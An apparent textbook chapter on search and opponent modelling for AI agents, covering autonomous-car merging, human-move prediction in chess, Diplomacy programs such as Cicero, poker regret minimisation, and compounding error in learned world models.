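### Influencing the other driver

A fixed probability takes no account of how the car approaches. A better model gives the driver a reward too, and makes each reply more likely the better it is for the driver:

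P(reply) ∝ exp(R_H(reply))

Here R_H is the driver's reward, and ∝ means that the probabilities are proportional to the right-hand side and add up to 1. Suppose braking lowers the driver's reward by 1 point. While the car stays in its lane, keeping speed lowers the driver's reward by 1.4, because of a slight risk of collision. The driver then yields with probability 0.60, merging is worth −2, and the car should wait. If the car first edges into the gap, keeping speed lowers the driver's reward by 3. The probability of yielding rises to 0.88, and merging is worth 6.4.

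Autonomous cars traditionally predicted where other drivers would go and stayed out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, made the car plan with its influence in mind. It chooses

u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

where x is the state, u_R is the car's plan, R_R is the car's reward and u_H* is the driver's best response to that plan. The calculation resembles minimax, since the car moves and the driver replies, but the driver maximises R_H instead of minimising the car's score. The researchers learned R_H by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

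A car using this method merged in front of the driver and relied on the driver to brake, whereas a car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind. It also blocked two lanes to make a driver move to a third lane, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get another driver to go first. Nobody had programmed these maneuvers. In a user study, the car seemed able to change people's driving in the intended ways.

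This kind of planning is risky because it relies on the other driver's response. If one driver in five isn't looking and never yields, the probability of yielding falls from 0.88 to 0.70, and edging in is worth only 1.1, less than waiting. The car is already partly in the gap when it finds out that the driver won't yield. The reward may also ignore the trouble the car causes other drivers. If the designer subtracted 8 points whenever another driver had to brake, the plan's value would fall from 6.4 to −0.6. The model also describes drivers as they behaved when the researchers collected the data, and people may respond differently once many cars push in.

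The exponential formula also assumes that people's errors are random, but real errors are often biased in one direction. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) studied drivers deciding whether to run a light that might turn red. When the light rarely turned red, people still preferred the safer choice, although it was worth less on average. The exponential model couldn't explain this, but a model that allowed for people overestimating the chance of a red light predicted their choices significantly better.

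An autonomous car that avoids influencing other drivers can misjudge what they want. In simulations in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a passive car did nothing that would reveal the human driver's preferred speed. It assigned increasing probability to the false hypothesis that the driver wanted to match the car's own speed of about 20 metres per second. A car that varied its speed to test the driver's reaction could learn the driver's preference, but the test also slows someone down.

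### Copies and limited reasoners

An agent with no data about others can assume that they reason as it does and run its own search from their position. This works when the other agent is a copy and the problem has one clear solution. Two copies of the minimax car that need each other's lanes would both wait. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a four-way stop, where a car has to follow human conventions rather than a solution it found by playing against itself.

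People also reason fewer steps ahead than a program can. In one game, everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects random picks, averaging 50, should pick 33. Someone who expects everyone else to reason that way should pick 22, and repeating this reasoning forever leads to 0, the only equilibrium. When the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran this game in 1995, many people picked numbers near 33 and 22 and very few picked 0, so a program that picked 0 because it assumed perfect reasoners would have lost.

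A designer who models limited reasoners has to decide how many steps of reasoning they take and what the simplest ones do. If the simplest driver always keeps speed, a merging car that reasons one step further waits. If the simplest car always merges, a driver who expects this brakes, and a car that expects the driver to brake merges. The method doesn't specify which starting assumption to use, so the designer needs evidence about real people to choose one.

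### Models learned from human play

Many recorded chess games are available as evidence of how people choose moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a network similar to AlphaZero's but trained to predict the move a person would play instead of the best one. Maia does not search. The researchers trained nine versions, each on games by players in one rating band, and each version predicted the moves of players rated near that band most accurately.

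Its successor Maia-3 receives both players' ratings and the last eight positions. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report that it predicted 57.1% of the moves in a test of 884,049 positions from fast online games. The first Maia predicted 51.6%, Maia-2 predicted 52.0%, and Allie, a network more than four times as large that also searches, predicted 55.9%. Even the same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position, as *Maia-2* (2024) points out, so no model can come close to 100%. An agent using expectimax needs good probabilities for all likely replies, so the share of correct first guesses measures only part of what it needs.

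The tests of the Maia models left out moves by players who were short of time. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two nearly identical networks, only one of which had access to the players' clocks. When players had less than 5% of their time left, they blundered on 11.6% of moves. The network with the clock blundered on 11.4% and the other on 9.5%. The first network's rate fell to 9.0% when the researchers gave it the same positions with plenty of time on the clock. The state used to predict human opponents therefore has to include their time pressure.

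Models can also adapt to one person. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes a method that starts from the most similar players in a well-studied set. Using only 20 games from a new player, it improved predictions for that player by about 1.9 percentage points, while ordinary retraining on so little data improved them by 0.5 points.

Strong chess players calculate, so adding search to a model should help predict their moves. Jacob and colleagues added a short Monte Carlo tree search to Maia. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated about 1900, but only from 51.1% to 51.3% for those rated about 1100. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) used Stockfish's scores to adjust the probabilities of Maia-3's 16 most likely moves. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1% for blitz players rated above 3000, but hardly changed for players rated 2500 to 2800, who are also very strong.

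Search can also make predictions much worse. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) added Monte Carlo tree search to a version of Maia-2 retrained on individual players, and accuracy fell by 18.7% on average. The search used an exploration constant of 1.5. Jacob and colleagues had found gains for 1900-rated players at both 1 and 2, so the constant alone probably doesn't explain the loss. A designer has to test whether search improves predictions of the people the agent will meet.

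### Three or more players

With more than two players, a single score is not enough, because a move that hurts one player may help another or not affect them. *Maxⁿ*, which Luckhardt and Irani introduced in 1986, gives each final position one score per player and assumes that each player maximises their own score. *Paranoid* search assumes that all the other players have allied against the agent.

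Suppose A moves and then B replies, with scores listed for A, B and C:

| A's move | B's possible replies | A's score under maxⁿ | A's score under paranoid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (6, 3, 1) or (1, 2, 7) | 6, because B prefers 3 to 2 | 1 |
| Y | (4, 3, 3) or (3, 4, 3) | 3, because B prefers 4 to 3 | 3 |

Maxⁿ plays X and paranoid search plays Y. If B's scores after X were both 3, they would not determine whether X was worth 6 or 1 to A, so maxⁿ's tie-breaking rule could decide the move.

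Paranoid search makes up for its unrealistic assumption, that all the opponents are allied against the agent, by searching deeper. The assumption turns the game into one between two sides, so alpha-beta pruning works fully. *On Pruning Techniques for Multi-Player Games* shows that maxⁿ allows only a limited form of it. With three players, 30 moves per position and six plies, there are 729 million final positions. In the best case, paranoid search examines only one move at each of the agent's two turns and every reply at the opponents' four, which leaves about 30⁴ = 810,000 positions. In matches between the two methods, paranoid search won easily at Chinese checkers and by less at Hearts, and they were about even at Spades.

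*An Overview of Search Techniques* includes a compromise called best-reply search, in which only the opponent with the most damaging reply moves between the agent's turns. None of these methods lets the agent look for an ally, which is a serious omission in games where players need each other's help.

### Using a prediction without depending on it

An agent can exploit a weakness it has found in another player, but doing so leaves it exposed if its prediction is wrong. Suppose a program predicts that its opponent at rock, paper, scissors will play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win counts 1 and a loss −1.

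| The program's strategy | Average if the prediction is right | Average against the best counter-strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Each a third of the time (equilibrium) | 0 | 0 |
| Paper two-thirds, rock one-third | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The mixture of paper and rock keeps two-thirds of the possible gain with a third of the exploitability. *Restricted Nash response*, which Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling developed for poker in 2007, finds mixtures like this one. It assumes that the opponent follows the prediction with probability w and otherwise plays whatever is worst for the program. In a game of opposed aims, the program chooses the strategy x that maximises

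w · u(x, predicted strategy) + (1 − w) · min over y of u(x, y)

where u is the program's average score and y is any strategy the opponent could use. With w = 0 this gives equilibrium play, and with w = 1 it gives the best reply to the prediction. In the example, the mixture is best for any w between 2/3 and 8/9. The designer can raise w as the program collects more observations of the opponent.

The merging calculation that assumes one driver in five is inattentive works the same way, with w = 0.8. But on a road, the worst case is a driver who would rather crash than yield, so a designer may prefer to assume ordinary human behaviour when the prediction is uncertain. Research on the board game Diplomacy led to a method of this kind.

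### Why self-play failed in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. All players write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches the attack. Players need temporary allies to make progress, although only one can win. Researchers often use the "no-press" version, in which players can't talk, so they communicate only through their moves.

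*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained entirely by self-play. On each turn, DORA samples promising orders for every player, scores the resulting positions with a neural network and computes an approximate equilibrium among those orders. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it won 87% of the points over 26 games against top human players.

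With seven players, an even share of the points is 14.3%. One DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, a program trained on human games, scored 11%, while one SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored 1.1%. Even two separately trained versions of DORA scored only 7.5% and 3.2% when each played alone against six copies of the other.

The likely explanation is that the game has many equilibria. Two players may both gain from an attack if they agree on who attacks and who supports, but each arrangement works only in a group that expects it. In a two-player game with opposed aims, equilibrium play is safe against anyone, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium self-play finds. In Diplomacy it matters a great deal, and more self-play can't reveal which equilibrium people use. When the same team started self-play with networks trained on human games and kept sampling orders from the human-trained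 network, the resulting program scored 36.3% playing alone against six SearchBots.

### Keeping the search close to human play

Imitating people has the opposite fault, since the copy makes moves that look human but plays worse than the people it copies. Jacob and colleagues combined imitation with search in a method called *piKL*. It assumes that each player i chooses a policy π_i to maximise

u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

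where u_i is the player's expected score, π_−i stands for everyone else's policies and τ_i is a policy learned from human games. The last part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the player departs from human habits:

D_KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log[π(a) / τ(a)]

The sum runs over all actions a. If the others' policies are fixed, the solution is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the expected score of action a. Since every player's Q depends on what the others do, the program repeats the calculation for all of them many times and averages the results.

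Suppose people in a certain position hold their ground 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, though attacking has an expected score of 0.3 and holding only 0.2. With λ = 1, the formula predicts an attack 22% of the time, close to the human rate. With λ = 0.1 it predicts 40%, and with λ = 0.01 nearly 100%. If τ gave every action the same probability, only the scores would matter, as in the formula for the driver's replies.

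The piKL search algorithm penalizes choices that depart from human habits, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In no-press Diplomacy, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitators. With λ = 0.001, it scored higher and predicted people better than the same search without the penalty.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used piKL during self-play as well. Their program, Diplodocus, draws λ from a range of values when it models the players, because some people stick to habit more than others. It then chooses its own orders with a low λ. The researchers tested it with 62 people over 200 games, each played by one program and six people.

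| Program | How it learned | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play kept close to human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker pull for some modelled players | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best reply to a pure imitation of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

Each program played only 50 games, and the standard errors were about 4 points, so the tournament was too small to show whether Diplodocus or BRBot was stronger. But in a much larger set of games between programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%. The researchers think BRBot learned to rely on blunders that the imitation model makes but people rarely make. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) used a similar range of λ values to model people of different skill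 levels in the cooperative card game Hanabi.

### Cicero

In ordinary Diplomacy, players negotiate privately before each turn, and nothing forces them to keep their agreements. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe Cicero, a program from the technology company Meta that plays this version in English. On each turn it works as follows:

1. A network trained on human games predicts each player's orders from the board and from that player's conversation with Cicero.
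2. piKL adjusts these predictions towards orders that would benefit the player.
3. Cicero picks the order with the best expected score against the predictions, plus a small bonus for orders that a person would be likely to give after the same conversations.
4. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes messages that fit Cicero's planned orders and the orders it hopes the recipient will give.
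5. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would lower Cicero's expected score.

Cicero repeats its planning whenever it sends or receives a message. In one position, playing France, it offered England a truce, and its moves depended on the reply. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would withdraw, and pulled back its own forces. When England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted about a 90% chance of an attack and defended. When England agreed only on condition that France leave two territories undefended, Cicero pulled back its fleet but kept its armies in place. Cicero discounts a promise when the player who made it would benefit from breaking it, and has no separate component for detecting lies.

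Giving the language model a plan improved the messages. Experts judged 93% of the messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76% for a language model that received neither the plan nor the board.

In 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league that didn't tell the other players which games included a program. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so a high score for Cicero lowers the others' average, and the fairer comparison is with an even share of 14.3%. Cicero also came second among the 19 players who took part in at least five games. This is good evidence that it could cooperate and compete with people in games with five-minute turns, though it sometimes contradicted its own plans and the short turns left people little time to examine its messages.

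Cicero's planning accounted only for how a message would affect the current turn's orders. The search could show that a deception would win a territory now, but not that it would lose Cicero an ally three turns later.

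## Choosing when others know things you do not

A chess program always knows which state it is in, because both players see the whole board. Poker players can't see each other's cards, and a buyer rarely knows the lowest price a seller would accept, so an agent in either position can't be sure which state it is in. Searching deeper doesn't solve this problem, because a state with hidden information may have no fixed value for the search to use.

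### A game that ordinary look-ahead can't solve

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) uses a version of rock, paper, scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. The table gives the program's score.

| Program plays | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Average if the opponent mixes 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
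| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Suppose the program moves first and keeps its move hidden until the opponent has replied. A one-ply search would assign an equilibrium value to the state after each possible move and pick the highest. All three values are 0, so they give the search no basis for choosing the equilibrium mix over always playing rock, which loses a point per game once the opponent switches to paper. In chess, exact values like these would be enough for perfect play.

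The zeros are correct only while the opponent keeps to the equilibrium mix. The opponent can't tell the three states apart, so it has to reply to all of them in the same way. Game theorists call such a group of states an *information set*. The opponent's best reply depends on how likely each state in the set is, which depends on the program's own policy, so the value of playing rock depends on how often the program plays it.

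A good choice can also depend on parts of the game that the players never reach. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, give the example of a coin that only its owner can see. The owner can sell it, which is worth $0.50 on average if it shows heads and −$0.50 if it shows tails, or let the other player guess which side is up. A correct guess costs the owner $1 and a wrong one earns the owner $1. The guesser should say heads 25% of the time, which holds the owner's average to zero. If the two sale values are swapped, the guesser should say heads 75% of the time. The guessing part of the game is the same in both cases, so a search that looks only forward from the guess can't find either answer.

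### Why averaging over guesses fails

A simple way to handle hidden cards is to guess them many times, solve each resulting game as if everyone could see everything, and choose the action with the best average result. Strong bridge and skat programs have used this method, and Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave note that it gives fast and effective estimates. But *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (Frank and Basin, 1996) uses bridge to analyse a flaw in the method called strategy fusion. The method assumes that the agent can choose a different plan for each hidden state, but the agent must choose one plan for all the states it can't tell apart.

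Suppose a fair coin has been flipped and a program can't see how it landed. The program can take $0.40 for certain, guess the side and win $1 if right or lose $1 if wrong, or pay $0.10 to look at the coin before guessing.

| Option | Average over guessed states | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Take the money | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Guess now | 1.00 | 0 |
| Look, then guess | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If a program samples possible states and evaluates each one as if the result of a hidden coin toss were known, it guesses correctly in every sample, so it chooses to guess now. More samples don't help, because each contains the same mistake. The program also never pays to look at the coin, because looking adds no information in any of the samples.

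Hiding information has no value in these calculations either. If the coin's owner used this method, the calculation would treat the guesser as able to see the coin too, so letting the guesser play would always appear to lose $1. The owner would therefore sell even when the coin showed tails, at a loss of $0.50. Letting the guesser play would have lost nothing on average against someone who says heads half the time. A poker program with this flaw would likewise calculate no gain from bluffing.

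### Regret minimisation

An agent can find a good mix by playing against itself and recording its regrets. *Counterfactual regret minimisation*, or CFR, measures how much better each action would have done than the policy the agent actually used. Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021), in *Student of Games*, give the rule. The regret for action a at information set s in round t is

rₜ(s, a) = vₜ(s, a) − Σ πₜ(s, b) vₜ(s, b)

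where v is the value of an action, π is the probability of choosing it, and the sum runs over all actions b. The agent adds up the regrets from every round to get a total R(s, a). Its next policy is

πₜ₊₁(s, a) = max(Rₜ(s, a), 0) / Σ max(Rₜ(s, b), 0)

The agent gives each action with positive total regret a probability proportional to that regret, and gives the other actions zero probability. If no action has positive total regret, it gives them all the same probability.

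In the doubled-scissors game, suppose both players start by giving each action equal probability and update at the same time. They always have the same policy, so each policy's average score is 0 and the regret for an action equals its value. The numbers below are for rock, paper and scissors, in that order.

| Round | Policy | Value of each action | Total regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, −1/3, 0 | 1/3, −1/3, 0 |
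| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −2 | 1/3, 2/3, −2 |
| 3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | −2/3, 1/3, 2/3 | −1/3, 1, −4/3 |

After the first round only rock has positive regret, so both players switch to rock. Paper beats rock, so they then shift toward paper, and by the fourth round both always play it, which would lose 2 points a game to scissors. The latest policy keeps changing, but the average of all the policies settles. After three rounds the average is 5/9 rock, 1/3 paper and 1/9 scissors, and its exploitability, the amount the best reply wins against it, is 1/3 of a point per game. After the fourth round, exploitability falls to 1/4. The guaranteed upper bound on exploitability shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds.

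In a longer game, the agent does this at every information set. It weights each value by the probability that chance and the opponent's moves would bring it to that point if it tried to get there. These weighted values are called "counterfactual", and the agent can use them to learn what to do even in situations that its current policy avoids.

A version of CFR essentially solved two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has nearly 10¹⁴ decision points. The no-limit game, in which players choose their own bet sizes, has more than 10¹⁶⁰. Programs for it therefore used to solve a simplified version that treated similar hands and bets as the same. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that each of four such programs could lose more than three big blinds a hand to an opponent that knew its strategy. A big blind is the larger forced bet that starts a hand, and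 a player who folded every hand would lose only 0.75 of one.

### Searching over shared beliefs

Look-ahead works again if the state includes what the players believe. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains this with a game in which each player holds one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee can see the cards. On each turn, the player announces the probability of taking each action with each card, 156 probabilities in all, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the card the player actually holds. Everyone then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each card.

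This game is strategically the same as the original, but it has no private information. Its state, called a *public belief state*, consists of everything both players have observed and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player's card. If the players' aims are opposed, this state has a single value.

In the doubled-scissors game, the belief about the program's hidden move is simply its mix of rock, paper and scissors. If the probabilities are p_R, p_P and p_S, the value to the program is

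V = −max(2p_S − p_P, p_R − 2p_S, 2p_P − 2p_R)

The three terms are the opponent's average scores for replying with rock, paper and scissors. Always playing rock gives the program −1, playing all three moves equally often gives −1/3, and the equilibrium mix gives 0, the highest possible value. A one-ply search can now find the right answer if it chooses between mixes rather than single moves.

An evaluation network therefore needs the beliefs about both players as input. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a network given only the public moves estimates a value that is not well defined. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) reports experiments in which search with belief-based values also worked in several games other than poker.

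Real opponents don't announce their strategies, so the program has to guess them, and this can go badly wrong. In the coin game, suppose the guesser expects the owner to refuse to sell 75% of the time with heads and 50% with tails. When the owner refuses, the guesser calculates a 60% chance of heads, so always says heads. An owner who knows this will sell with heads and refuse with tails, earning an average of $0.75 instead of zero.

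*Safe* solving prevents this. When the program recalculates its strategy partway through a game, it assumes that, for each card the opponent might hold, the opponent can leave with whatever it could have earned against the program's old strategy. The program therefore rejects a new strategy that does well only against the expected mix of cards, and it never becomes easier to exploit than before.

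### From poker programs to a general method

Brown and Sandholm used safe solving in Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University. Libratus calculated a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, then worked out the later part of each hand in more detail as it played. In January 2017 it became the first program to defeat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. It beat four of them by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, when professionals consider 50 a sizable margin.

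Libratus always searched to the end of the hand, so it needed a precomputed strategy for the early rounds, and computing that strategy took millions of processor hours. In the paper that introduced the doubled-scissors game, Brown and colleagues stopped the search earlier and let the opponent choose one of several strategies for the rest of the hand. The opponent had to make the same choice in all the states it couldn't tell apart. The resulting program ran on an ordinary four-core processor and beat two earlier champion programs.

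DeepStack, developed mainly at the University of Alberta, computes its strategy during play rather than in advance. At every decision it runs CFR on the next few actions and uses a neural network to evaluate the states where it stops. The network receives the public cards, the size of the pot and the probability of every hand for both players, and returns a value for each hand. These probabilities change with every iteration of CFR, so DeepStack must evaluate the same states repeatedly, whereas a chess program needs to evaluate each state only once.

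DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won by 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Eleven of them completed the full 3,000 hands, and it beat ten of those by a statistically significant margin. A test program that exploited older poker programs heavily found no weakness in DeepStack, though that program tried only simple replies. Moravčík and colleagues also proved that exploitability stays below

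k₁ε + k₂/√T

where ε is the largest error in the evaluation, T is the number of rounds of CFR, and k₁ and k₂ are constants for the game. More search reduces only the second term, so it can't make up for a bad evaluation function. To play at normal speed, DeepStack considered only a few bet sizes, and the proof doesn't cover that shortcut.

DeepStack's network learned from random poker situations. ReBeL, built by Brown and colleagues, learns from the belief states that come up when it plays against itself, much as AlphaZero learns from its own games. When Brown's team trained a network on random beliefs instead, it learned nothing useful. ReBeL beat the professional Dong Kim over 7,500 hands by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 69 thousandths. Its network needs an input for every private hand a player might hold, which is impractical when there are too many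 possible hands.

Student of Games extends this approach to games with and without hidden information. It alternates between running CFR on a small tree and adding promising new states to the tree. It beat Slumbot, a strong open-source poker program, by an average of only 0.007 big blinds per hand. In Scotland Yard, where detectives chase a player whose position is usually hidden, it won 55% of its games against a program that averaged over guesses. Student of Games used 400 simulations per search, while its opponent used 10 million. The opponent played no better with 10 million simulations than with 1 million, which is consistent with its remaining errors coming from its method rather than from too few samples.

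The general method was weaker than a specialized one in games without hidden information. In Go, a version of Student of Games won only 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero. Schmid and colleagues suspect that Monte Carlo tree search is more efficient than CFR when both players can see everything.

### Obscuro and fog-of-war chess

In fog-of-war chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. The positions consistent with what both players know can number 10¹⁸, compared with about 1.6 million combinations of private cards in two-player hold'em. The earlier poker methods would have to list all of these positions.

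Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, avoid this in their program Obscuro. On each turn it works as follows:

1. It updates a list of every position consistent with its own observations, usually no more than a million, and samples a few hundred.
2. It adds these to the tree from its previous turn and removes any position that it knows the opponent knows it has ruled out.
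3. It runs a fast version of CFR on the tree while adding new moves, and evaluates new positions with Stockfish 14.
4. It chooses at random between at most three of the most probable moves, and often plays the most probable one.

The second step can remove positions that matter, so Obscuro has no general guarantee of finding an equilibrium. Stockfish also evaluates each position as if both players could see it, which is the same kind of mistake made when averaging over guesses. The mistake does less harm at the horizon, because CFR still accounts for hidden information in every earlier move. Fog-of-war chess is similar enough to ordinary chess for Stockfish's scores to be useful.

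| Opponent | Games | Obscuro's result |
|---|---|---|
| Previous best program | 1,000 | 834 wins, 33 draws, 133 losses |
| People rated 1450 to 2006 | 100 | 97 wins, 3 losses |
| The top-ranked human player | 20 | 16 wins, 4 losses |

Obscuro was the first superhuman program for fog-of-war chess. Its games against people used the usual fast time limit of three minutes per player plus two seconds a move. The top player had a night between the two days of the match to study the first ten games.

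Zhang and Sandholm also tested parts of Obscuro separately. They replaced Stockfish's evaluation with a simple formula that counted pieces and visible squares. This version scored 18% against the full program but 55% against the previous best program, so good search can partly make up for a crude evaluation. Obscuro also scored 70% against a version that randomised more freely. An equilibrium may require some randomness, but a program with only an approximate solution can lose by occasionally playing a bad move.

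### Top play from a trained policy

Stratego hides even more information, because each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. Google DeepMind (2022) described game-tree search as not scalable enough for Stratego, and its program DeepNash used none. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes how self-play trained DeepNash's network to choose moves directly.

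Ordinary self-play can keep cycling through policies, as in the CFR example. DeepNash prevents this by penalising departures from a reference policy until learning settles. It then uses the resulting policy as the new reference and repeats the process, which in theory leads to an equilibrium. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and reached third place.

These results made DeepNash look stronger than it was. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out that most players had left Gravon by then, and that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy they could learn to exploit. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

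A stronger example comes from Generals.io, an online game in which players expand their territory under a fog of war and try to capture the enemy's base. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a policy for seven days on four graphics processors, scoring it only on whether it won or lost. Training began with the two bases close together, because an untrained policy almost never found a distant one. The finished agent doesn't search, and ran on a laptop at the game's speed of two moves a second. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month test.

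The agent may have learned to track hidden information without an explicit belief state. Straka and colleagues found a part of the network whose attention seemed to follow the enemy base. On turns after the two sides had met but before the agent had seen the base, this attention peaked on the correct one of 64 map patches 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. This doesn't prove that the agent uses the information to choose its moves.

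### When search is worth adding

Sokota and colleagues have since built Ataraxos, a superhuman Stratego program that uses search. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful human player in the game's history, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. Its training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

Before each move, Ataraxos uses a second network to sample likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces. It plays out its candidate moves on these boards, averages the results and raises the probability of the moves that did best. This averages over guesses but avoids strategy fusion, because each simulated player chooses moves using only the information that player would have. A penalty also keeps the new probabilities close to the trained policy, as in the piKL method used for Diplomacy.

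Comparing Ataraxos with and without search gives better evidence than comparing different games. Search raised its Stratego rating from 2095 to 2218, which gives it an expected score of about 67% against the version without search, but it took about 300 times as much computation per move. When the researchers removed the penalty, the rating fell to 1733, because the search exploited quirks of its own policy that other opponents didn't share. In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per player, the policy alone beat Niemeijer 26–21 with 3 draws. The version with search then beat him 31–14 with 5 draws, even though he had already played 50 games against a similar opponent.

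Hidden information therefore doesn't by itself make search necessary. A trained policy can be enough when the agent has to act quickly and the designer can simulate the same game many millions of times. Search is more useful when the agent has time to think and a choice depends on exact calculation, as it often does in fog-of-war chess. It also suits a designer who has the rules and a reasonable evaluation function but can't do much training. Obscuro needed no training on fog-of-war chess, although its evaluation came from a program trained for ordinary chess. Zhang and Sandholm didn't test it against a policy trained like the Generals.io agent, so we don't know whether fog-of-war chess requires search.

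All of these programs relied on exact rules. Ataraxos used them to play 163 million training games, which would be impossible for a robot that had to learn by negotiating with real people.

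## Predicting consequences when no rulebook exists

A delivery robot has no exact rules for how far a box will slide when pushed, or for where a person in the corridor will step next. Its transition model has to be a hand-written simulator or a network trained on recorded transitions. Either will make mistakes, and a search that looks several steps ahead feeds each mistake into the next prediction.

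### How errors build up

Suppose a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that it gets h steps all right is 0.95ʰ, which is 0.86 for three steps, 0.60 for ten and 0.36 for twenty. To have a 90% chance of getting all ten steps right, the model would need to predict each one with about 99% accuracy.

For positions and speeds, the size of an error matters more than whether there is one. Let the model add an error of ε at every step, and let each step multiply the existing error by L. If the errors all point the same way, the total after h steps is

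ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1))

With ε = 1 cm, the error after ten steps is 10 cm if L is 1. If L is 0.8, as it might be for a robot that corrects small deviations by following a wall, the error is 4.5 cm. If L is 1.2, as it might be for a ball bouncing between obstacles, the error is 26 cm. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists contact between objects among the hardest things to predict over long periods, because a tiny difference can abruptly change what happens next. It describes several remedies for compounding error but concludes that none eliminates it.

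Searching over many plans makes the problem worse. Suppose a robot compares 100 plans that each have a true value of 5 points, and its estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 7.5, so the robot picks a plan that looks much better than it is. Kapitonova and Ball (2026), in *Neuro-Inspired Inverse Learning for Planning and Control*, found a related problem when they trained a network to produce action sequences that scored well in a learned model. If the model's training data covered too few situations, the network learned to exploit the model's errors. Training the model on random movements, which covered more situations, reduced the problem.

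### Short look-ahead and frequent replanning

An agent that looks h steps ahead estimates the worth of a plan as

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(h−1)r_h + γʰV(s_h)

where the r's are predicted rewards, γ is the discount factor and V is the evaluation function. Looking further ahead makes the estimate depend less on V and more on the model. Suppose V can be wrong by 2 points, γ is 0.9, and the first predicted step adds 0.05 to the error, the second 0.10, the third 0.15 and so on.

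| Steps ahead | Error from the evaluation function | Error from the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.05 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 0.30 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 0.75 | 1.93 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 2.75 | 3.45 |

Looking ahead three steps works best here, and looking ahead ten steps is worse than not looking ahead at all. With exact rules, the model would add no error, so looking further ahead would always help in this calculation.

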